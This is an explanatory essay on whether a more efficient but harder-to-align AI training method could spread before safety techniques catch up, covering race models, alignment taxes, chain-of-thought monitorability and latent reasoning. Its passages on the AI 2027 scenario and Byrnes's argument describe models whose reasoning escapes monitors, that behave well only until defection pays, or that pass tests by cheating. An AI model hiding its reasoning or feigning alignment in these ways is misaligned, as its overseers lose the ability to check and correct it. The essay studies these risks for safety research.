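# Whether a harder-to-align AI method could be found first and outpace safer approaches

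## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. How hard that is depends partly on the *method* used to build a system, meaning its training procedure or network architecture. Developers choose methods largely by how much capability each one gives for the money, and a method that does well by that measure may produce systems that are harder to steer or check than the ones they replace. Some researchers worry that such a method could come first and spread through the industry before anyone knows how to make it safe.

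In a hypothetical case, a company can train its next model with method A for $300 million or with method B for $100 million, and the two models would do equally well on every test of ability. (These sums are realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.) Models built with A write out their reasoning in English, which the company's software can read, while models built with B reason in internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers will work out how to check B's models twelve months after B appears. Until then, every rival has to decide whether a model it can check is worth three times the price. If most choose B, it will already be running in products and offices by the time the checks exist.

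The worry needs four claims to hold together:

1. There is a method that gives more capability for the money and is harder to align than the method it replaces.
2. Someone finds it early, before an equally good method that is easier to align and before safety techniques that suit it.
3. It spreads from its first user to the other companies at the frontier.
4. Safety work lags, so that the techniques are still missing when systems built with the method can do serious harm.

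Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. The cheap method may turn out to be as easy to align as the old one, rivals may be unable or unwilling to copy it, or safety researchers may need only a month, not the year assumed in the example. If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. The claims also affect one another. A method that spreads fast leaves less time for safety work but also lets more researchers study it.

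### How developers build and train a language model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called *weights*. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result to the next, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token use information from relevant earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

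Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict how each passage continues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which works well for mathematics and code. Using such a program is a form of outcome-based training, which rewards the final result regardless of the steps that led to it.

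Earlier gains in AI capability came mostly from larger models and more data. Since January 2025, the same review finds, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Much of that extra computing goes into the *chain of thought*, the text a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. The review gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line of the riddle to fit that answer. A reasoning model took the lines one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the bean.

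### Why a transformer has to write things down

The chain of thought matters for safety because a transformer cannot do without it on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. Inside the network, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move from a late layer back down to an early one. A result computed near the top can therefore feed a long further calculation only if the model writes it out as a token, which re-enters at the bottom. When a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write out intermediate results, much as most people do long division on paper.

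In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much a model can do between one written token and the next. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, between two points that a person can read. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Longer texts barely change these bounds. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps.

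Other designs allow much greater depth. In one form of *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its internal numbers straight back into itself without turning them into tokens. The depth then grows in proportion to the number of thinking steps, and a thousand steps would take the 27-billion-parameter model from under 12,000 to more than 11 million. If a model carries a memory of raw internal values from one query to the next, its size and the length of the text no longer limit the depth. These figures are upper limits on what an architecture permits, and a model may do less hidden reasoning than they allow.

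A model's chain of thought is intelligible because pre-training on human writing leaves the model using words roughly as people do, not because the architecture requires it. Korbak and colleagues therefore claim only that people can understand the chain of thought "by default". They add that on tasks easy enough to do without a chain of thought, a harmless-looking one is weak evidence of safety.

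### What makes a method more or less alignable

*Alignability* is how easily developers can get systems built with a method to behave as intended, and check that they do. Three features of a method affect it.

One distinction is whether a system's goals come from human examples or from reward. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pre-training is the safer source, because a model that learns to continue human text picks up ordinary human conduct along with human skill, whereas reward selects for whatever succeeds. He illustrates how much pre-training contributes with figures he admits are guesses. The chance that a model produces a correct proof of some difficult theorem might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after training on checkable answers. On those figures, pre-training supplies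 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in improvement, so nearly all of it still comes from imitation. Byrnes expects this reassurance to weaken if reward comes to supply more of the improvement. His argument is theoretical, but older systems have shown the hazard of reward, as when a game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Another is whether people can read the system's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge this for any intermediate product of a model, text or otherwise. A researcher can test whether someone who sees only that product can answer questions about what the model did, or can ask what training pushed the product towards. Text that training shaped to imitate people or satisfy human raters should stay readable. A chain of thought under strong pressure to be useful for solving problems is less likely to, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues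 think today's chains of thought are still readable mainly because pre-training has shaped them more than reward has. Korbak and colleagues warned of designs that remove the need for text, such as recurrent depth, which runs some of the layers several times before each token.

The remaining feature is whether the system keeps learning after release. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its January 2026 post, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes its security tests and then keeps learning from its users, some of whom are security researchers with legitimate questions about software flaws. Six months later, the assistant knows far more about exploiting such flaws than it did when it passed, so the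 test results no longer describe it accurately. Continual learning would also remove the advantage of doing safety training near the end of the process, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, because later learning could overwrite it.

The difference from current practice is one of degree. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that features that let a model remember its users are already in wide use, while changing the weights after release is still a research topic. Developers do already update released models by further training, and even that complicates testing. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

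A method can do well on one half of alignability and badly on the other. Process-based training, which rewards a model for each step that a supervisor judges sound, might make models reason more safely. It might also teach them to produce reasoning that looks sound, which would make the chain of thought a poorer guide to what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues allow for a developer accepting a small loss of readability in return for a large gain in alignment.

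### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, defines the *alignment tax* as the extra money, developer time, computing power and lost performance involved in making sure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning the system makes it useless. In the invented case, a company that wants a checkable model faces a tax of either $200 million, if it stays with method A, or a year's delay, if it waits for the checks on method B.

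Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability, which he measures by the extra computing needed to recover it. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to make up the loss, the tax is 100%. A development tax covers the researchers, computing and paid human feedback that alignment requires. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, his rough guess was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built from. A time-to-deployment tax is the time alignment adds before a model can be released. The alignment work for GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time of the essay OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

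The tax can also be negative, when a safety technique makes the product better. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the unaligned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The result was strong for its date, but the technique mainly made models more helpful, and Leike notes that the result leaves out content restrictions, which may add a tax of their own.

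According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had the idea of an alignment tax, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises an April 2020 talk in which Christiano distinguished two responses, *paying* the tax and *reducing* it. Developers can be persuaded to pay it individually, or groups of them can arrange to pay it together. The tax can be reduced by advancing methods that are already alignable or by making other methods more alignable. For methods A and B, paying means that developers stay with A for the year. Reducing means finding a version of A with a lower tax or getting the checks for B ready sooner.

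Work on continual learning is a current example of trying to reduce it. A model can store memories in text, which people can read, or in its weights, which they can't, and the cheapest mixture depends on the design. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that safety researchers steer the field towards designs whose cheapest mixture keeps more memory in text.

### Performance, cost and date

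A tax matters to the outcome only if it costs a developer something that decides the competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, written for the research group AI Impacts, gave the standard way of saying what that might be. A system is *performance-competitive* to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, *cost-competitive* to the extent that it is as cheap to build and run, and *date-competitive* to the extent that it is ready as soon. Leike's three taxes line up with these, each being a loss on one of them. The invented case looks like this:

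| Option | Performance | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, with its existing checks | equal | $300 million | now |
| Method B, unchecked | equal | $100 million | now |
| Method B, with checks | equal | $100 million plus the checks | in twelve months |

Only the unchecked version of method B passes every test. The checked version fails on date, though it passes on cost if the checks are cheap. Method A passes on date but fails on cost.

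Kokotajlo's own examples were safety proposals. He thought training the most advanced systems to hold human values would be very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get right and so likely to be late. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, which trains systems to imitate people and then scales them up, would probably be ready in decent time but be weaker on cost and performance. He called these judgements "hot takes", and they are now more than six years old, but the distinctions between performance, cost and timing have held up better.

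Whether high cost or delay is fatal to a method depends on how AI develops. If one system, or one company's family of systems, suddenly improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, the completion date settles almost everything. Kokotajlo's example is a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but which loses because it takes 100 days longer to build. High cost matters little then, since a project so close to success can attract the money it needs. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually, across decades, a delay of a year matters little and the best combination of price and performance wins. In the invented case, a developer could pay for method A if the jump were sudden, and the checked version of B would arrive in time if the change were gradual. The case is hardest when cost and date both matter.

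Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for a moderate race to be first. Too much time pressure leaves nobody time to align anything, but with none, designs that cut ethical corners have years to turn a small cost advantage into dominance.

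## The view that competition favours the more efficient method, safe or not

People who hold this view expect the cheaper or stronger method to win, however hard it is to align, because a developer that refuses it falls behind one that accepts it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which focuses mainly on the United States and China, describes building human-level AI without regard for its safety as "faster and easier" than building it safely, so "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may finish first. The support it cites for the claim that unsafe development is faster and easier is an unpublished paper from 2022, so the claim is better read as a common assumption than as a measurement.

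On this view, a riskier but more efficient method could win even if no developer is reckless. Each may dislike the risk and still take it, believing that refusing would only let a competitor who accepts it take the lead.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea as a game in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rivals, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

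If two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and the second spends nothing on safety, the second scores 0.8. To win, the leader must keep its safety level *s* below 0.2, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster. With a safety level of 0.5, the leader would score 0.5 and lose to the second team, whose AI is certain to cause a disaster.

Whether the second team would cut its safety that far depends on enmity, *e*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, it must drop its safety just below *s* minus the capability gap, and that lower figure becomes its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader's chance of success is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as the gap divided by *e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With the example's gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at full enmity, the same as against a reckless rival,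 and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity drives safety to zero.

This result assumes that the teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which no team knows even that. Capabilities are random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

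| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information all raise the risk in this model, with two exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for all teams' capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

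Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each team's expected payoff. With two teams, full enmity and public capabilities, each can expect about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety. A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to share extreme profits. In the model, it lowers enmity because losing to a rival that shares its winnings is less bad.

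There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their taste for risk alone did not explain what they chose. The players had no regulators, staff or reputation to consider, so the experiment is better evidence that a race creates pressure to develop unsafely than of how far a company would give in to that pressure.

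### Choosing a method instead of a level of safety

In the race model, developers can adjust their level of safety gradually. Choosing between methods A and B is closer to choosing between two set levels of safety, at least for a time.

Suppose that method A allows a safety of 0.9 and method B only 0.3, and keep the capabilities at 1.0 and 0.8. If both teams use A, the leader wins with a score (capability minus safety) of 0.1 against −0.1, and its AI is 90% likely to succeed. If the second team switches to B, it scores 0.5 and wins. Switching is worth 0.3 to the second team, while staying with A is worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*), so it switches if enmity (*e*) is above two thirds. The leader must then switch too in order to win, and its AI is only 30% likely to succeed.

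This differs from the original model in two ways. First, safety drops abruptly instead of gradually. When enmity rises from 0.65 to 0.68, safety falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while in the original model it would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.29. Second, the change is hard to undo. Once both teams use B, a leader that returns to A on its own loses to the team still using B, even if enmity has fallen well below two thirds. Unless enmity is total, both teams would be better off if they returned to A together.

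A more efficient method puts pressure on the leader only when the gain is larger than the lead. If B added only 0.1 to a team's score, the second team could not overtake, and the leader could stay with A. The race is therefore more dangerous when teams are close together, as in the original model. A team using B also cannot make up for the missing safety by spending more if nobody has yet invented the techniques it needs.

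Armstrong and colleagues discuss methods only briefly. They thought the technology largely determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking, so nobody could do much to change it. The best option they saw was to steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a related bargain, in which the weaker competitor gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for being first is large, it prevents a race only if the gap between the competitors falls in a middle range.

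### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that developers act strategically. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies build many different systems, and they copy and extend the ones that do well. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. On this account, a method can persist for generations after any particular model has gone.

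Competition can spread AI traits that people would not have chosen. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents will generally do better because they have all the same options and a few more, although they may rarely use the extra ones. Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it helps a system spread at people's expense, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to the choice of method. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs has behaved selfishly in this sense, because it has reduced human control.

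Hendrycks supports this view with the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second using rules people could read and separate parts they could check. AlphaZero, developed in the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself. It soon became far stronger than Deep Blue and could learn other games, but nobody could see directly why it made a move. Over the same decades, AI more broadly moved from hand-written rules to hand-chosen features and then to learned features, with less human oversight at each step. Hendrycks writes that "performance has been at the expense of many key safety properties".

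The history shows developers quickly giving up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about a choice like the one between A and B. Deep learning could do things that the older programs could not do at all, so developers would have switched to it despite any realistic alignment tax. Their switch is therefore little evidence of what they would do about a method that merely cut costs. Deep Blue was also safe because it could only play chess, not because of its design.

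Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that AI developers direct a great deal. They think a better comparison than natural selection is domestication, in which breeders picked animals for docility and obedience. Even a ruthless market might select AI systems for the same qualities, since buyers want them. This objection is strong where developers can see the trait in question and are willing to pay for it. It is weaker against a method whose faults are hard to detect, because developers cannot select for a quality they cannot observe.

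### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario, is the best-known story of such a choice. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model, Agent-2. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 working as researchers help make latent reasoning practical, and OpenBrain builds its next model, Agent-3, to think that way instead of in text.

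The reasons for the change all concern performance. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the numbers inside the network. The internal state that the model would otherwise have to compress into that token contains thousands of such numbers, so passing the state on directly could carry over a thousand times more information. With this and a better training procedure, Agent-3 becomes a cheap superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

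By April in the scenario, the more efficient method has made the model harder to oversee. Researchers who used to read a model's reasoning now have to ask Agent-3 to summarise its thoughts or try to decode the numbers it thinks in. The safety team cannot establish whether the model has the goals they wanted. Managers reply that current techniques seem to work and leave it to the doubters to prove otherwise. By July the trailing American companies want regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

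The *AI 2027* scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, and it comes with caveats. As far as its authors knew, no leading company's best models yet fed their internal state forward. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify less efficient training. An ordinary transformer can learn to predict every word of a known sentence at once, while a model that feeds its internal state forward has to take the words one at a time. The authors expected the trade-off to improve by April 2027, as techniques got better and post-training, where the handicap matters less, made up a larger share of the work. They also said the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic". In July 2025 they moved their median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder a year and a half later. OpenAI's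 GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does use recurrent depth, though far less of it than Agent-3 would need.

Even people who believe the scenario, then, think adoption depends on whether the benefits of latent reasoning outweigh its drawbacks. While they did not, companies kept readable reasoning without having to sacrifice anything for safety.

### If there is no single winner

In the race model, the first team to finish wins everything, however narrow its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a probability. A competitor whose performance is *k* (its capability minus its safety) beats a rival whose performance is *j* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*j* − *k*))). The number *m* measures how decisive a lead in performance is. When *m* is zero, each competitor has an even chance of winning,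 and as *m* grows, the stronger competitor's chance approaches certainty.

In the worked example, a leader that insists on a safety of 0.5 against a reckless rival has a performance of 0.5 against the rival's 0.8. The leader always loses in the original model, but it wins 43% of the time when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, and only 5% when *m* is 10. This is why more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. For a new training method, *m* probably starts low and rises. Rivals can ignore the method while it is speculative, but face pressure to adopt it once somebody has shown that it works.

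They also qualify the earlier result about information. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, making capabilities public is safer than each side knowing only its own.

Having several survivors does not make the world safe, however. In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology do harm too, the danger rises with the loser's share of the total effect on safety, since each side bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Independent risks also add up across companies. If five companies each run a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 41%.

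The competitor that is behind may not be the first to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states will deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use the technology unless it first catches up with the leader.

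### If nobody knows how large the gain is

In practice, developers have to guess how much a new method will save. This uncertainty ought to slow adoption, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the safest case is when no team knows any team's capabilities. But uncertainty also gives a developer a reason to test the method. In the invented case, method B saves $200 million, so a small trial costing $5 million is worth running if the chance of getting that saving is above 2.5%. Uncertainty then delays the choice only until the trial ends, unless small trials are a poor guide to large models.

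Not knowing how far rivals have got can be worse than not knowing enough about the method. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. They add that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. A company that wrongly believes its competitor has made an efficient but opaque method work may adopt one itself unnecessarily.

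### If customers want safety

In the race model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If customers value safety enough to restore half of the lost score, the leader in the worked example can reach a safety of 0.4 against a reckless rival, instead of 0.2. If they restore all of it, the alignment tax is zero and the race is no longer dangerous. Hendrycks accepts that some such incentives exist but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

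How much customer demand helps depends on which kind of safety customers can recognise. They notice when an assistant ignores instructions or invents facts, and they switch to another. Few could detect a flaw that would show only if the model had far more power. So the market should push hardest for methods that make today's products reliable, and this will help keep more powerful models alignable only if the same methods happen to do both.

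### Why better safety techniques may not relieve the pressure

Better safety techniques may reduce risk less than expected, because companies can use them to build stronger systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this using a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe of the trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose that a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and a new technique cuts the risk at that level to 5%. The company could keep the lower risk, or it could build a stronger system that brings the risk back to 10%. Competition pushes it towards the stronger system. Economists call this risk compensation, and a familiar example is drivers who go faster because they wear seatbelts.

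Companies can offset a safety advance by taking more risk, but only up to a point. If they are already near the highest performance they can reach at an acceptable cost, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. A modest safety advance therefore does the most good among companies that care little about safety. Among fairly careful companies it may encourage more risk-taking, and only large advances are sure to help. A safety advance could even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely outside the model.

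*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the effect for laboratories that divide their computing between research, safety and customers. Its figures depend on one model's assumptions and are useful mainly for their direction. Racing laboratories start with half of their computing in research. If a rule makes them all spend 25% on safety, they put the remaining 75% into research, and the risk from racing is still 53.6%. If safety work becomes a quarter more productive, they raise research to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. A harder-to-align method corresponds to a fall in that productivity. If it falls by a quarter, the laboratories raise research to 95% of their computing instead of slowing down to compensate, and the risk reaches 89%.

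## The view that a new kind of AI will appear suddenly and be harder to align

The race models assume that several developers know about the efficient method and can choose whether to use it. Steven Byrnes expects that most of them will never have that choice. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that a small group will discover a far more efficient kind of AI, and that it will go from obscurity to *superintelligence* before anyone else can react. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. "Foom" is AI safety slang for such a jump, and "doom" is the disaster he thinks would follow. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect superintelligence to grow smoothly out of today's large language models.

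### The human brain as proof

People can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of being. Byrnes thinks language models will never do this on their own. When he wrote, AI systems could do parts of it, but people had to set the tasks and keep the project on course. He doubts that further training or better software around the models will change that. He reasons that some algorithm can do it, since human brains can.

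Byrnes also thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple. The plan for a brain fits into the human genome, which is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet without any change to that design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. He attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. It starts out more or less random and learns from there. There are dozens of theories of how it works, but they contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models. He concludes that a learning algorithm able to reach human level exists and that researchers have missed it so far, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

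Such a system would not need to be adapted to each new job. Byrnes expects it to learn as a person does at the controls of an unfamiliar robot, getting much better within hours without anyone running a research project first.

Some people doubt that the cortex uses an unknown algorithm. One commenter on the essay cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who wrote that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several architectures now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. If so, the brain is weaker evidence that AI research is missing an idea. Still, people learn from far less data than language models do, and nobody has fully explained why.

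### How large and how fast the jump would be

Byrnes offers these figures as guesses:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess (2025) |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system from scratch | about one consumer gaming graphics card |
| Research between the first impressive result and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that step | 0 to 2 years |
| People or groups able to build it once the method is known | tens of thousands |
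| Wait until the method arrives | probably 5 to 25 years |

Byrnes bases the hardware figure on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the essay. He puts it at a thousandth of the computing that went into training language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². A commenter estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much, which would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 five years later. A small company could afford the computing under either estimate, so whether the algorithm exists matters more than which estimate is right. Byrnes expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre chips, which might cut a full training run to a couple of weeks.

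Byrnes's research figure is the more unusual one, since *AI 2027* estimated that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years. His figure is much smaller because he expects a brain-like system to learn differently from language models. Language models become useful early because they learn by imitating what people have written, but imitation also makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess. Bringing AlphaZero up to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but taking it well beyond that level took very little more. On this view, the hard part of the research happens while the system still looks useless, and the system will be nearly finished before it impresses anyone with something that language models cannot do.

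After that, the improvements are easy. Developers could enlarge the system, run it faster, make copies and merge what the copies have learned. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would suddenly make sense. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027* using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of progress is the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Progress jumps in *AI 2027* because AIs that do research multiply the effort, whereas in Byrnes's account it jumps because the difficulty falls sharply. His account therefore works even if no AI ever does AI research.

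### What it would mean for developers and governments

Of the four claims that make up the worry about efficient methods, the claim that the methods would spread from company to company hardly matters here, since a single group would be enough. Byrnes doubts that the group would even release a product before it had superintelligence, because training would be so cheap that it would not need revenue, and its engineers could spend their time better on improving the system.

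As in the race model, a large lead would give a group time to be careful. Byrnes grants that a group far ahead of the others could use its lead for testing if it kept its algorithm secret, but he thinks this would give it months at best. The lead would disappear if the algorithm leaked, since tens of thousands of others could then use it.

He is just as pessimistic about regulation. Governments can count giant data centres, but he thinks the dangerous research consists of people testing toy models and openly publishing the results. Public campaigns against language models might even help these researchers, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either. Many of them already describe their work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "interpretability". Safety researchers would therefore have to finish their preparations while the new method still looked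 irrelevant.

### Why he expects it to be harder to align

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes bases his view that imitating people is a safer source of behaviour than reward on a difference in how language models and brains learn. A language model turns what it observes directly into behaviour, since it produces text by predicting the next word. Brains do not work this way. In his example, someone who sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some.

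Most people feel a pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A system without such drives could learn all the facts about human kindness without wanting to be kind. It would behave well whenever that served its goals, and its developers could easily mistake this for good character.

This kind of AI would get its goals from its reward function, the code that scores what it does. In people, the equivalent sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and makes eating when hungry feel good and pain feel bad. Nobody knows how to write code that makes kindness rewarding in itself. A language model also uses common sense to interpret an instruction in English, whereas a computer runs code exactly as written, so the AI may satisfy its reward function in a way its developers never wanted.

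Byrnes sees two further difficulties. A brain-like system, like any that keeps learning, could change so much after its safety tests that the results no longer apply. Developers also could not count on the new systems to help with alignment. He thinks that by the time the systems were good enough to do that research, turning them into superintelligence would take only a little more work, while alignment would still need new ideas.

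Language models could develop the same problem. Byrnes describes a pre-trained model as a mixture of behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice only until the model could gain by acting otherwise, and much incoherence. Training on human preferences removes much of the incoherence but cannot separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same to a rater. Outcome-based training then rewards whatever succeeds, which he expects to favour the second kind. He sees this as a trade-off in which developers gain competence by losing some alignment. They can reduce the loss, for example by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, but he does not know whether they can eliminate it.

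Byrnes's argument is theoretical, and humans are the hardest example for it to explain. In his account, human brains also learn from reward, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes takes this as proof that a suitable reward function exists, and his research is an attempt to find it. He considers the problem less hopeless than Yudkowsky does, but when an interviewer pressed him in February 2026 for the chance of an AI catastrophe, he said 90%.

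### The objections and his replies

One objection is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano and concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also notes that mathematical proofs can be short and still take a long time to discover, and that the Riemann Hypothesis remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize.

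These examples only partly support Byrnes. Suitcases and baseball bats never attracted nearly as much research as AI does. The Riemann Hypothesis shows that an idea can elude many clever people, but not that finding it would change the world within two years. Nuclear chain reactions fit best, and they required physicists to understand the underlying physics first. Byrnes replies that AI may be waiting for a similar piece of understanding.

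Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival method gets going. *Foom & Doom 1* says they will not get there, "not soon, not ever". It does not argue the point, and says that events will probably settle it quite soon.

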